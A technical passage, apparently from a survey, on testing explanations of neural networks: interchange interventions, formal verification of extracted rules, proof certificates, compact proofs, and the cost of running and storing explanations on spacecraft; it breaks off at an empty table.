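External fidelity is 100%, and testing more inputs could not change that. To test the steps, we have to claim that some part of the program corresponds to some part of the network. We pair "only the first" with the OR unit.

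We now run both on (0,0), but set each of the paired steps to the value it has on (0,1). In the network, the OR unit becomes 1 and the AND unit stays at 0, so the answer changes to 1. In the program, "only the first" is 0 on both inputs, so the answer stays at 0. The answers differ, so the two paired steps do not play the same role.

This swap is an *interchange intervention*, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). The input that runs through the whole system, here (0,0), is usually called the base, and the input that supplies the replacement value is called the source. *CAuSE* (2025), which uses such swaps to explain classifiers, reverses the two names.

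### Causal abstraction

The test treats the network and the program as causal models. According to *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, a causal model consists of variables and an equation for each that gives its value from the values of the others. An intervention sets a variable to a fixed value and leaves the other variables' equations unchanged.

A program is a causal abstraction of a network if corresponding interventions always have the same effect on both. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), this must hold for every pair of base and source inputs, so a single mismatch is enough to reject the pairing of program variables with parts of the network. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) works through an example of such a mismatch, in which a value computed from the source input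 is swapped into the run on the base input. The program is fully understood, so the swap's effect on it is known in advance. The network has to be run, and under the chosen pairing it responds differently from the program.

Real networks rarely match a program perfectly, so *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses a score for approximate matches:

interchange intervention accuracy = swaps after which both give the same output ÷ all swaps tested

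For XOR, four bases and four sources make 16 swaps. The network and the program agree after 10 of them, or 62.5%. In four of those 10, the base and the source are the same input, so the swap changes nothing. In the 12 swaps between different inputs, they agree only half the time. A program that computed OR and AND and paired them with the right units would score 100%.

Changing the pairing does not improve the original program's score, since pairing either of its steps with either unit gives the same 62.5%. *Causal Abstraction* also allows a variable in the program to correspond to a pattern across several units, but that cannot help here. The step "only the first" depends on which input was 1, and this cannot be calculated from the OR and AND units because they have the same values on (0,1) as on (1,0).

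The same test reveals the problem with the XOR program from xDNN(ASP), even without the weights. On (0,1), the lower unit is at 0.746 and the upper unit is not low. By the program's rules, replacing 0.746 with either 0.223, the lower unit's value on (0,0), or 0.923, its value on (1,1), should make the upper unit low. One replacement is a decrease and the other an increase, so at most one of them can lower the upper unit. Across all 12 swaps between different inputs, the program and the network disagree about the upper unit at least five times, whatever the weight between the two units is. The program still has perfect external fidelity if the network answers all four inputs correctly.

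Interventions can also support an explanation. One was among the tests that Biloš and colleagues' descriptions of two table-reading networks passed on most datasets.

### Objections to the swap test

A mismatch is evidence only against the tested pairing of the explanation's steps with parts of the network. The XOR network is small enough that every pairing can be ruled out, but a network with thousands of units has too many to try. The best of many pairings also needs a second test on fresh inputs, like the best of many rule sets.

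Swaps can also put a network into a state that no input would produce. For example, with (1,1) as the base and (0,0) as the source, the AND unit is on while the OR unit is off. One could reasonably ask why the network's behaviour in such a state should matter. This objection doesn't apply to the six mismatches in the OR-and-AND example, because each leaves both the network and the program in a state that some ordinary input also produces.

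The objection is stronger for the XOR program from xDNN(ASP), because the swaps there combine one unit's activation on one input with the other three units' activations on another, and no ordinary input produces that combination. The program still correctly summarizes which activations occur together on the four inputs, but it doesn't correctly describe how the lower unit affects the upper one. Whether the mismatches matter depends on which of these the reader wants.

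Testing every swap soon becomes impractical. A thousand inputs give a million combinations of base and source for each pair of variables, and swapping several variables at once multiplies that number. One has to test a sample instead, which leaves the same uncertainty as a fidelity score estimated from a sample.

An explanation can also score well because it has very few steps. A lookup table of the four XOR answers has no intermediate variables to swap, so it passes as long as its outputs are right. An accuracy score is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the steps tested.

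Some researchers train for agreement instead of only testing for it. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* trains a network to have the internal structure of a chosen program. *CAuSE* uses training to reduce the difference between two models' output probabilities after matching swaps. This may produce networks that are easier to explain. But changing a network's weights creates a different network, so the result cannot explain the original. A small average difference in training also doesn't rule out mismatches on other swaps.

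### When the rules make the decision

Some recent systems keep detailed traces without facing this problem, because their rules make the decisions. *NEUROSYMLAND* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses landing sites for drones. A neural network labels the regions in a camera image, for example as grass, water or a person. Other software works out properties such as flatness and nearness, and stores the labels and properties as facts with probabilities. A fixed set of logical rules then derives which regions are hazardous.

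A language model drafted these rules, and experts tested and corrected them before use. They were not extracted from a network. The trace lists the facts and rules behind each conclusion. In one test scene, a skateboard park, the rule against landing near people fired in nine frames, the rules about obstacles and walls fired in four frames each, and a rule about vegetation fired once. The trace also gives each rule's average proof weight, which was 0.89 for people and 0.97 for walls.

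These records show why the system rejected a region, but they are not enough to reproduce the final choice of landing site. The system also requires a region to stay free of hazards and keep a stable shape over several frames, then ranks the remaining regions using weights that depend on the mission. In the skateboard park, Qian and colleagues changed only these weights between safe landing, emergency and rescue missions, keeping the image labels and rules fixed. A full trace would therefore also need the sequence of frames and the weights.

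Even a complete trace would not show how the network produced the labels that the rules use. In another scene, the network labelled the paved landing area as gravel and some pipes as paved area. The system applied its rules correctly to these false labels, so a replay would reproduce the mistake without revealing it. Qian and colleagues suggest that most of the system's remaining failures came from perception errors, which the rules cannot explain.

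An earlier design would at least preserve the evidence needed to find such errors. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) propose routing all of a robot's information through one central component, which would store the raw sensor data, the beliefs the robot formed from the data, and the plan those beliefs triggered. In their example, a rover in a nuclear waste store goes to waypoint C because it believes an obstacle blocks the way to B. The operator could ask why the rover went to C, get that belief as the answer, and look at the stored image to see whether there was an obstacle.

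The design also includes a "dry run", in which the robot evaluates an instruction without carrying it out. An inspector could ask why the rover can't go to a certain point and learn that the point is too close to a drum. Unlike a replay, a dry run can show what the rules would do in a case that has never come up. Luckcuck and colleagues had not yet built the system, and neural networks would handle only narrower tasks, such as recognising objects. An inspector could use the system's log to see how the robot chose a plan, but not how a network recognised an obstacle.

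### Measuring errors step by step

Silva (2026), in *A Symbolic Neural CPU for Quantization-Simulated Writeback and Interpretable Program Execution*, does compare a neural network's steps with a reference. The usual direction is reversed, since the reference is a simple simulated computer and the network learns to imitate it. The computer holds numbers between 0 and 1 in a set of registers. Each instruction applies one of eight operations to two registers and writes the result to a third. Because the network has to choose an operation and update the registers at every step, one can score several things separately:

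- *final error*: the average difference between the network's registers and the reference's after the last instruction;
- *trace error*: the same average over all steps;
- *gate agreement*: the share of steps at which the network chooses the reference's operation;
- *destination error* and *preservation error*: the error in the register that an instruction should change, and in those that it should leave alone.

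Final error can miss a mistake. If the network writes a wrong number at step 3 and overwrites it at step 10 before anything else uses it, the final registers are still correct. Trace error counts the mistake at every step until it is overwritten.

In one version, the network rounded each result to eight bits, as a small processor might. Silva compared it with a reference that didn't round:

| Instructions in program | Final error | Trace error | Gate agreement | Programs with every final value within 0.01 |
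| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 0.0020 | 0.0011 | 100% | 74% |
| 200 | 0.0038 | 0.0045 | 100% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 0.0025 | 0.0026 | 100% | 70% |

The network chose the right operation every time, despite the poor figures in the last column. When Silva replayed test programs on a reference that rounded its results in the same way, both errors fell to zero, so all of the apparent error in those tests came from comparing two number formats. Anyone who compares a trace with a network on a small device could make the same mistake, so the trace should also record how the device rounds.

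The perfect gate agreement is less impressive because each instruction specifies the operation to use, and the network applies the same built-in arithmetic as the reference. The network mainly has to pass the instruction on correctly. When Silva hid the operation and tested the main model on new tasks and lengths, the final error rose to 0.343 out of a possible 1. The best variant still had an error of 0.243.

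Training on the operations also made a large difference. A version trained only on the register values had a final error of 0.041 on programs of 200 instructions, but it chose the reference's operation at only 74.5% of steps. The final registers alone would have given little warning of the mislabeled steps.

However, the network can name the wrong operation and still calculate the right result. In this simulated computer, AND and MUL both multiply their inputs, so exchanging them never changes a register. In the longest programs, one version of the network chose the same operation as the reference at only about 96% of steps, yet its register values were exact. Silva suggests that it sometimes picked a different operation with the same result. Such steps count as errors in gate agreement, but comparing register values cannot detect them.

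## Can agreement be proved for every input?

Fidelity scores, stress sets and swap tests all rely on samples, so they can miss disagreements on untested inputs. An *exact check* takes one rule at a time and either proves that it holds for every input in a region or returns an input for which it fails.

Such a check searches for a counterexample to the rule. For Rule A, "alarm if x1 and x2 both exceed 0.6", a counterexample is a pair of readings, both above 0.6, for which the network raises no alarm. A solver takes the rule's condition and the opposite of its conclusion, and searches for an input that satisfies both. Verification papers call the result SAT (satisfiable) if such an input exists and UNSAT if none does, so UNSAT means that the rule holds.

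Rule A has no counterexample, because two numbers above 0.6 always add up to more than 1.2. Rule C, "no alarm if x2 is at most 0.6", fails at (0.9, 0.5), where the network computes 0.9 + 0.5 − 1.2 = 0.2 and raises an alarm. Lowering C's threshold from 0.6 to 0.2 would make it true, since x1 can't exceed 1, but it would then cover 20% of the square instead of 60%.

### Why the cases multiply

A ReLU unit is *on* when its total is positive and *off* otherwise. If we fix every unit as on or off, each number in the network becomes a weighted sum of the inputs. Finding a counterexample then means solving a list of linear equations and inequalities, which linear programming does quickly.

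The alarm's network has a single unit, so checking Rule A takes two cases. If the unit is off, x1 + x2 is at most 1.2, which is impossible when both readings exceed 0.6. If the unit is on, the output is x1 + x2 − 1.2, and the network stays silent only if this output is 0 or less, which is impossible for the same reason.

Each additional unit doubles the number of cases, so 20 units give 2 to the power 20, or 1,048,576. At a thousandth of a second per case, checking them all would take about 17 minutes. Checking every case for 50 units would take more than 35,000 years.

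Most cases contain no inputs. Suppose the twenty units share one layer and the network takes two numbers as input. Each unit then switches on or off along a straight line. Twenty lines cut a plane into at most 211 regions, so nearly all of the million on-off combinations never occur.

Solvers avoid listing the empty cases by calculating the range of each unit's total within the rule's region. Under Rule A, the alarm unit's total lies between 0 and 0.8, so the unit is always on and the solver doesn't need to consider the case where it is off. Under Rule C, the total lies between −1.2 and 0.4, so the solver has to consider both cases. It recalculates the ranges in each case and drops a case as soon as they rule out a counterexample, a method called *branch and bound*. Many tools first run a quick search for a counterexample, because finding one disproves the rule, so there is no need to attempt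 a proof.

### Wurm's hardness result

Wurm also proves that checking rules against one given ReLU network is co-NP-complete, even for rules that test one input at a time. It is therefore co-NP-hard, like the earlier problems about contradictory and exhaustive rule sets.

The proof builds a network from a logical formula that is true only when all its clauses, such as "p or q or not r", are true.

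1. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1.
2. Two groups of units turn that input into a value for "true" and a value for "false". At least one of the two is always 0.
3. For each clause, another group adds the three relevant values and caps the sum at 1.
4. The output unit adds up the clause values and subtracts one less than the number of clauses, so the output reaches 1 only if every clause does.

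The rule to check is "if all inputs lie between 0 and 1, the output is below 1". It is false exactly when some combination of true and false satisfies the formula. A fast way to check every such rule would therefore solve every formula of this kind quickly, as in his proof about consistent rule sets.

The same network shows how little we can learn from a sample. Suppose the formula has 50 variables and only one combination of values satisfies it. The output is then 0 everywhere except in a corner that takes up at most 1/2^50 of the input space. The rule "the output is always 0" would have nearly perfect fidelity, and random testing would almost certainly never show that it is false.

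True rules may also be harder to prove than false rules are to refute. A list of which units are on and which are off is enough to show that a rule is false, because it leaves only a linear system to solve. If every true rule had a short proof, the classes NP and co-NP would be equal, which most complexity theorists doubt.

These results do not show that checking a typical trained network is hard. Wurm built his network to encode a formula, and training might never produce anything like it. His proof for networks with only yes/no units reveals even less about networks, since it puts the whole formula into the rule's condition and adds a conclusion that can never be true. All the difficulty is then in the rule, and the proof works with any network. Practical difficulty depends on how many units stay undecided in the rule's region, which has to be measured.

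### Thrun's intervals

In 1994, Thrun was proving that extracted rules hold for every input. To test a rule, his validity interval analysis restricts the output to the range that contradicts the rule's conclusion. It then uses linear programming to tighten the ranges of all the units, working layer by layer, forwards from the inputs and backwards from the output. If any range becomes empty, no input can break the rule.

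For Rule C, we add the assumption that the alarm sounds. Since x2 is at most 0.6, x1 must exceed 0.6, and since x1 is at most 1, x2 must exceed 0.2. The tightening stops there without leaving any range empty, so the rule remains unproved, but any counterexample must have x1 above 0.6 and x2 between 0.2 and 0.6.

A rule may still be true if the ranges stay non-empty. Thrun's method handles each layer separately and so loses some of the connections between units, which he acknowledges can prevent it from confirming correct rules. The check is therefore not exact, although every rule it confirms is true.

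He used it on a network that modelled a robot arm with five joints, to find which joint positions were safe and which would drive the arm into the table. The method began with a single position, for which the rule was trivially true, and widened the ranges as long as the proof still worked. One rule kept only two of its ten original limits. Under this rule, which covers 17.1% of all positions, the arm is safe if the second joint is at most 90.5° and the third at most 27.3°.

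| Proved rules | Share of positions covered |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

(Thrun's text also claims that 11 rules cover more than half of the space, which doesn't fit these figures.)

The alarm example shows why coverage rises so slowly. Four true rules cover 68% of its square. The first is Rule A, the second is "no alarm if both readings are at most 0.6", and the other two give "no alarm" for the strips where one reading is at most 0.2 and the other is above 0.6. The network's boundary cuts diagonally through each of the two small squares that remain. If we divide each of these into four, the network gives the same answer throughout two of the quarters, so one rule can cover each of them, but the boundary still cuts the other two. Eight rules therefore cover 84% and sixteen cover 92%, and each further halving of the uncovered area doubles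 the number of rules.

The original rules A, B and C cover every input but are wrong on 16% of them, whereas the eight proved rules are never wrong but leave 16% of inputs uncovered. The proved set is much better for a safety case because it shows which inputs are uncertain. Lal and Mithal's NN2Rules, which is exact by construction, avoids this gap only because its inputs are categorical and so have finitely many combinations.

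### Prophecy: rules about the units inside

Thrun suggested that a decision tree learner could supply the candidate rules and his method could check them. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, used a similar approach with conditions on hidden units instead of inputs. For many inputs, they recorded which units were on. They then trained a tree to predict the network's output from that record and used Reluplex, an early solver for ReLU networks, to check rules from the tree.

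Their main test case was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The network they chose takes the distance, angles and speeds of two aircraft and recommends one of four turns or "clear of conflict". It has six hidden layers of 50 units each, so its 300 hidden units have 2^300 on/off combinations, a 91-digit number.

Learning took 45 seconds per layer and gave 25 rules. One pattern in the fifth layer matched 109,417 of the 384,221 recorded inputs, all with the output "clear of conflict". Reluplex proved a rule based on it within five minutes, but only after the researchers strengthened the pattern twice.

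They also turned this pattern into 3,600 rules with conditions on the inputs and proved all of them, taking about a minute for each. The rules came from 5,532 recorded inputs, or about 1.5 per rule. These were 5% of the inputs that matched the pattern. Some other patterns remained unproved after 12 hours.

To make the patterns readable, Gopinath and colleagues converted them into ranges for each input, and experts on the system confirmed that some of the results were new and valid. One example fixes two of the five inputs at exact values, the intruder's speed at 300 and its heading angle at −2.83. If those inputs vary continuously, a random input has no chance of matching the rule. A proof is therefore of little use until we know how much of the input space the rule covers.

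The hidden-layer rules were more useful as intermediate steps in proofs. To prove that a set of situations always leads to "clear of conflict", one can first prove that those situations produce the fifth-layer pattern, and then that the pattern produces the output. For one known safety property, this took 7 minutes in total, compared with 31 minutes for a direct proof. For two harder properties, the pattern matched only 69% and 58% of the recorded inputs in the region, so proving them required many separate cases.

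Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, turned the method into a tool that calls a later solver, Marabou. For each class, the tool takes the rule that matches the most training inputs and tries to prove it in up to three rounds:

1. It draws a box around the matching training inputs, and another around their hidden values, and asks whether any input within both gets a different class.
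2. If that fails, it fixes the hidden values to those of one example.
3. If that fails too, it fixes the input as well.

The third round always succeeds because it only confirms the network's answer for a single input. A "proved" result can therefore cover anywhere from one image to thousands, so a report should state which round produced the proof. Even a first-round proof covers fewer inputs than the rule as written, because it leaves out inputs beyond the range of the training data.

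The paper works through two rules for a network that reads handwritten digits:

| | Rule for the digit 5 | Rule for the digit 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer | 10 units | 32 units |
| Matching training images | 4,332 | 917 |
| Result | proved in the first round | proved against six of the nine other digits; the solver timed out on the rest |
| Time | 15 seconds | 20 minutes |

The quick proof is not very impressive. The ten-unit layer seems to produce the ten digit scores. If so, the rule requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and the scores for eight of the other nine digits to be below that. The rule therefore already guarantees that 5 outscores those eight digits, and the solver is needed only for the comparison with 9.

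The rule for 2 describes an earlier layer and is a more realistic test. On new images it was right 94.7% of the time, counting as failures the cases where the network called another digit a 2. So the rule may be false, and if it is, no solver could have finished the proof.

Gopinath and colleagues report no overall proof rate, so these examples don't show how often the tool succeeds. They also extracted rules from CLIP, a much larger model that matches images with captions, but only tested those rules on further images. The rule for correct classifications was always right on the training data and right 67% of the time on new data.

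### Had nobody checked extracted rules before?

Verification had been attempted before Wurm wrote that, to his knowledge, "no attempt in verification was made until now". Thrun's paper is almost entirely about verification, and the 2019 work on ACAS Xu proved thousands of extracted rules with a general-purpose network verifier.

*Fanoos* (Bayani and Mitsch, 2020) answers questions about a controller, such as "when do you move at low speed?" It divides the input space into boxes, bounds the controller's output over each, and describes the boxes that could fit the question. The answer covers every situation that fits, but may also include some that don't. If the user adds the word "usually", the system switches to sampling and the guarantee no longer holds.

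Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, checked explanations of single decisions. Each explanation lists inputs whose current values are supposed to determine the output, whatever values the other inputs take. For the alarm at readings of 0.1 and 0.9, the first reading alone explains why the alarm stays silent, because with it fixed at 0.1 the sum can't exceed 1.1. A verifier can confirm such an explanation with one query, and one more query per input is enough to remove the inputs it doesn't need.

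They extend this to controllers that act repeatedly. The direct method copies the network once for each step, so explaining ten decisions means verifying a network ten times the size. They avoid much of that work by using the limits on which states can follow each other.

Bassan and colleagues also treat it as well known that verifying neural networks is NP-complete. That problem asks whether a counterexample exists, which is the opposite of asking whether a rule holds. Wurm's contribution is therefore narrower than he suggests. He works out how the kinds of rule relate to each other and shows that the hardness extends to M-of-N rules and to rules about rising and falling outputs. The second kind compares two inputs, so his proof uses two copies of the network side by side.

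### What size of network can verifiers handle?

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 tasks, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The networks range from about 100 parameters (weights and biases) to 138 million:

| Benchmark | Purpose | Parameters | Inputs | Tasks |
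| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| safeNLP | classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 5 | 186 |
| MalBeWare | classifying malware | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 4,000 | 150 |
| TinyImageNet | classifying images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 |
| cGAN | generating images | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 |
| VGGNet16 | classifying images | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 |

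The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 tasks, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 and found a counterexample in 1,182. A deliberately simple program, which searches for a counterexample and then computes one round of bounds without splitting, solved 46%, so many of the tasks don't need an elaborate search.

These figures don't mean that one could verify an extracted rule for a network with 138 million parameters. Only 18 tasks involve that network, so the overall rate is almost no evidence about it. More importantly, the image tasks usually test whether the answer stays the same when each colour value in one picture shifts slightly, in one set by at most 1/255 of the range. A rule that covered even 1% of all possible images would need a proof over a far larger region, with many more undecided units. ACAS Xu is a better guide to what rule checking demands, because it has five inputs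 and its properties span wide ranges of them.

Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such error, two other tools had 58 and 94, and a new, unfinished tool had 955, at least partly because of a late bug. The organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance, so they find errors by comparing the tools' results. If one tool reports a proof and another produces a valid counterexample, the proof was wrong, but a false proof can go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample.

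The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Still, few people would want to base a safety claim on their own reading of such code.

### Proofs that a small program can check

A verifier can store its proof as a *certificate*. A much smaller program can then check the proof without repeating the search, so we don't have to trust the verifier.

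Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but showing that none exists requires a separate certificate. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes the certificate that the Marabou solver produces, a tree that gains a node whenever the solver splits a unit into its on and off cases. At the end of each branch, the certificate must show that the remaining linear constraints contradict each other. The Farkas lemma guarantees that a short list of multipliers can always show this.

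For Rule A in the "off" case, the constraints are:

- x1 > 0.6
- x2 > 0.6
- x1 + x2 ≤ 1.2

With all three multipliers set to 1, the first two inequalities add up to x1 + x2 > 1.2, which contradicts the third. The solver may have to search for the multipliers, but the checker only has to multiply, add and compare. The "on" case also ends in a contradiction, so one split and two short lists of multipliers prove the rule.

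In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added this mechanism to Marabou and tested it on 113 queries that the solver had declared UNSAT. The checker rejected 77 branch endings, probably because of numerical instability. A rejected ending leaves the proof incomplete but doesn't show that the rule is false. At least 36 queries had complete proofs, since the 77 rejections could affect at most 77 queries.

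The certificates leave some of Marabou unchecked. The solver simplifies each problem before it starts recording the proof, so an error at that stage would produce a valid proof for the wrong problem. The 2024 version also supports proofs for only some of the solver's features.

Proof size is another obstacle. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) point out in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* that a proof tree grows with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of units. Even a small network may need a proof that takes a lot of memory, which matters if an onboard computer with little storage has to check it.

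A proof checker can itself make mistakes. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025), Marabou's built-in checker is a C++ program that uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. For example, x1 = 0.1 and x2 = 0.2 satisfy the constraints x1 ≥ 0.1, x2 ≥ 0.2 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0.3. But in standard double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3, so a checker that didn't account for rounding would find a contradiction and accept a false proof.

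*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a replacement checker that reads Marabou's proof trees. Imandra is a system for writing programs and proving them correct. A short checker can realistically be verified, unlike most solvers built for speed.

Rounding affects the counterexamples too. For readings of 0.60003 and 0.60004, the alarm network outputs 0.00007, which is just enough for an alarm, so Rule A is right. A judge who ignored errors of up to 0.0001 would treat that output as no alarm and conclude that the rule fails. Earlier competitions allowed a fixed tolerance like this, so in principle a proof and a counterexample for the same property could both have counted as correct. In 2026 Ladner and colleagues still gave points for counterexamples that relied on the tolerance, but no longer let them overturn another tool's proof. The competition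 doesn't yet require certificates for proofs, although its organisers call this a longer-term goal.

### Proof length as a measure of understanding

Proofs can also help to judge an explanation, because a better understanding of the network gives a shorter proof that settles more inputs. Someone who knows nothing about the alarm network can settle 84% of inputs by cutting the square into eight boxes, or 92% with sixteen, while someone who knows that the network adds its readings can settle every input with one inequality.

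Gross and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained small transformers to pick the largest of K numbers, using 151 random seeds and four values of K. They wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies, each of which guarantees a minimum accuracy for a given model. They assessed each strategy by how much computation its proof takes and how close the guaranteed accuracy comes to the true accuracy.

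The longest proof is brute force, which runs the model on every input. With 64 possible numbers and four numbers per input (K = 4), that is about 16.8 million runs, and the result is exact. Shorter proofs replace most of those runs with claims about how the model works, such as which earlier numbers it attends to. They generally gave weaker guarantees, but more faithful accounts of the mechanism gave tighter ones. The guarantee is about the model's accuracy at its task, so it isn't a fidelity score. Because the proof is built from the explanation, a poor explanation leads to either more computation or a weaker guarantee.

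The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. No explanation accounts for every detail of the weights, and a proof has to cover the worst case for the unexplained part. If ten unexplained terms can each shift a score by 0.05 either way, the proof must allow for a shift of 0.5, although terms with random signs would typically add up to only about 0.16. Further layers can multiply this allowance until the guarantee is useless. This makes the approach doubtful for large models, where the unexplained part is likely to be much larger.

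A follow-up, *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024), applied the test to networks that had learned to combine permutations. A proof based on its explanation took about a third as long as brute force and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the models. Explanations from earlier papers had seemed plausible when published but gave no useful guarantee, which is the kind of weakness the test is meant to detect.

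### Counting bits instead of operations

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation that works on the theory of making AI systems safe, proposed a different measure in 2024. *Surprise accounting* adds two quantities, both in bits:

total surprise = surprise in the explanation itself + surprise left in the behaviour once one accepts the explanation

Suppose the alarm sounds on 300 pairs of readings that all exceed 0.6. To someone with no explanation, each alarm is as surprising as a coin landing heads, which is 1 bit, so the total is 300 bits. An explanation that states the two weights and the bias to 8 bits each reduces the total to 24 bits, because none of the alarms is then surprising.

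The two measures can rank explanations differently. A huge calculation with a simple description takes many operations but few bits, while a lookup table needs little computing per answer but many bits. The two approaches also treat the unexplained remainder differently. A proof must allow for the full 0.5 in the example above. The center's *heuristic explanations* may use the typical 0.16, on the assumption that the ten terms are unrelated, which is dropped if someone finds a pattern. This avoids the worst-case allowances that weaken compact proofs, but a rule that holds only under such an assumption could still fail on some input.

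The center's next experiments studied behaviour too rare for sampling to find. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared ways of estimating how often small language models produce a given unlikely output. They scored the estimates by their error instead of counting bits. Methods that steered the search towards inputs likely to trigger the output did better than methods that extrapolated from the model's internal values, and both did better than plain sampling.

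## What do running and checking an explanation cost on board?

A proof search can run overnight on a server, but a spacecraft or drone has to make its next decision on time with the computer it carries. An explanation adds several kinds of work, and each runs into a different limit, so it helps to account for them separately:

| Entry | What it covers | Units | Usual place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
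| Extraction | querying or analysing the network and building the rules | operations, memory | ground |
| Execution | applying the rules to each new input | worst-case time, energy per input | on board |
| Trace storage | keeping a record of each decision | bytes per day | on board |
| Transmission | sending traces down, and rules or certificates up | bytes per contact, energy | radio link |
| Checking | replaying traces, searching for proofs, checking certificates | operations, memory, worst-case time | mostly ground |

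Antunes and Podobas (2026), in *FPGA-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Missions*, give the standard count for a layer in which every unit receives every input:

operations = 2 × number of inputs × number of outputs

The factor of 2 is there because each weight requires one multiplication and one addition. The alarm network has two inputs and one output, so it needs four operations. Rules A, B and C need at most four comparisons, so running the explanation here takes about as much computation as running the network.

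Extraction can take far more computation. A network with 14 inputs, hidden layers of 503, 503, 503 and 111 units, and two outputs needs about 1.14 million operations per input. If TREPAN queried it 10,000 times at one leaf, that would take 11.4 billion operations. A 200 MHz processor would need almost a minute per leaf if it completed one operation per cycle, which is probably optimistic. Extraction should therefore be done on the ground unless the network changes in flight.

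### Computers that have flown

*Learning in Orbit* (Lupu, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes how widely flight computers differ. The main computer on the Perseverance rover, launched in 2020, has a radiation-hardened 200 MHz RAD750 processor and 256 MB of memory. The small helicopter it carried used a commercial smartphone processor.

One experiment on a small satellite used an NVIDIA Jetson TX2 NX, a commercial graphics processor, with a 1 TB drive. It trained a network in orbit to find the Moon in thermal images, and the satellite used the network's output to turn towards the Moon. Later in 2025, the company Starcloud trained a small language model in orbit on an H100, a processor built for data centres. That year, the tiny satellite PROMETHEUS-1 ran a trained classifier on a much less powerful processor, an STM32 microcontroller.

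The newest processor to have flown is therefore a poor guide to what a given mission can use. Antunes and Podobas warn that ordinary commercial parts are typically inadequate in harsh radiation, and that graphics processors often produce more heat than a spacecraft can easily shed. The two authors favour field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Radiation-tolerant versions exist, but they cost more and may be slower.

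### A day of traces

Suppose the alarm makes ten decisions a second and stores a 32-byte record of each. The record could use eight bytes for the time, eight for the two readings and four for the version of the rules. The remaining twelve bytes could hold four for the rules that fired, four for the outputs of both the rules and the network, and four for a checksum.

10 × 32 × 86,400 seconds = 27,648,000 bytes, or 27.6 MB a day

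At that rate, the traces would fill Perseverance's memory in about nine days, but the satellite's 1 TB drive would take about 99 years to fill. Transmission may be the tighter limit. To send each day's traces in ten minutes, the radio would have to transmit 369 kilobits a second.

The input usually takes up most of a record. If a detector reads 256 numbers at four bytes each, storing them takes 1,024 bytes per decision, or 885 MB a day at ten decisions a second. Spacecraft often store their sensor data anyway, so a record could point to the stored readings instead of copying them, but only if those readings keep the precision the network used.

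### Bern2Edge: rules as a circuit

In *Bern2Edge*, Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in unusual detail what it takes to run extracted rules. They train a small student network to imitate a much larger trained network, the teacher, a process called *distillation*. They then build either the student itself or rules extracted from it as a circuit.

Each unit in the student has an adjustable activation curve, called a Bernstein polynomial. The unit first rescales its total to a number t between 0 and 1. Its output is then:

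output = c₀b₀(t) + c₁b₁(t) + … + cₙbₙ(t), where bₖ(t) = (n choose k) × tᵏ × (1 − t)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The coefficients c₀ to cₙ, which the student learns during training, set the shape of the curve. In most of the experiments n is 3, so each curve has four coefficients.

Extraction begins by dividing each of these curves at its peaks, troughs and inflection points, and at evenly spaced points. Only curves for units in the first hidden layer are divided. Each total in that layer is a weighted sum of the inputs, so each piece of a curve becomes a condition of the form "this weighted sum lies between these two limits".

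1. The method combines up to three such conditions into a candidate rule, and gives the rule the class that the student most often predicts for the training inputs it covers.
2. It calculates the rule's *purity*, the share of those inputs for which the student predicts that class.
3. It selects rules one at a time, favouring those that cover many new inputs and penalising overlap with rules already chosen.
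4. It keeps only the largest weights in each condition and rounds them to eight bits.

When two rules conflict, the circuit follows the one with the higher purity, so a trace has to include the purity values. In tests on the Adult census data with a 32-unit student, between 70 and 308 inputs triggered conflicting rules, depending on the penalties. Varying the penalty for conflicts had almost no effect on accuracy, so an accuracy score would not reveal the conflicts.

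If no rule applies, a small decision tree gives the answer. Gamal El-Din and colleagues chose the tree mainly because it was accurate and needed little compute. On the inputs left to it in one test on the Adult dataset, the tree was right 72.1% of the time and the student 71.9%. That accuracy makes it a sensible backup classifier, but it agreed with the student on only 87.7% of those inputs, so it is a weak explanation of the student.

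The following table compares circuits for the student and its rules on the Adult data. Multiplier blocks are parts of the chip dedicated to arithmetic, and small chips have few of them.

| Hidden units in student | Multiplier blocks, student | Multiplier blocks, rules | Cycles, student | Cycles, rules | Accuracy lost by using rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
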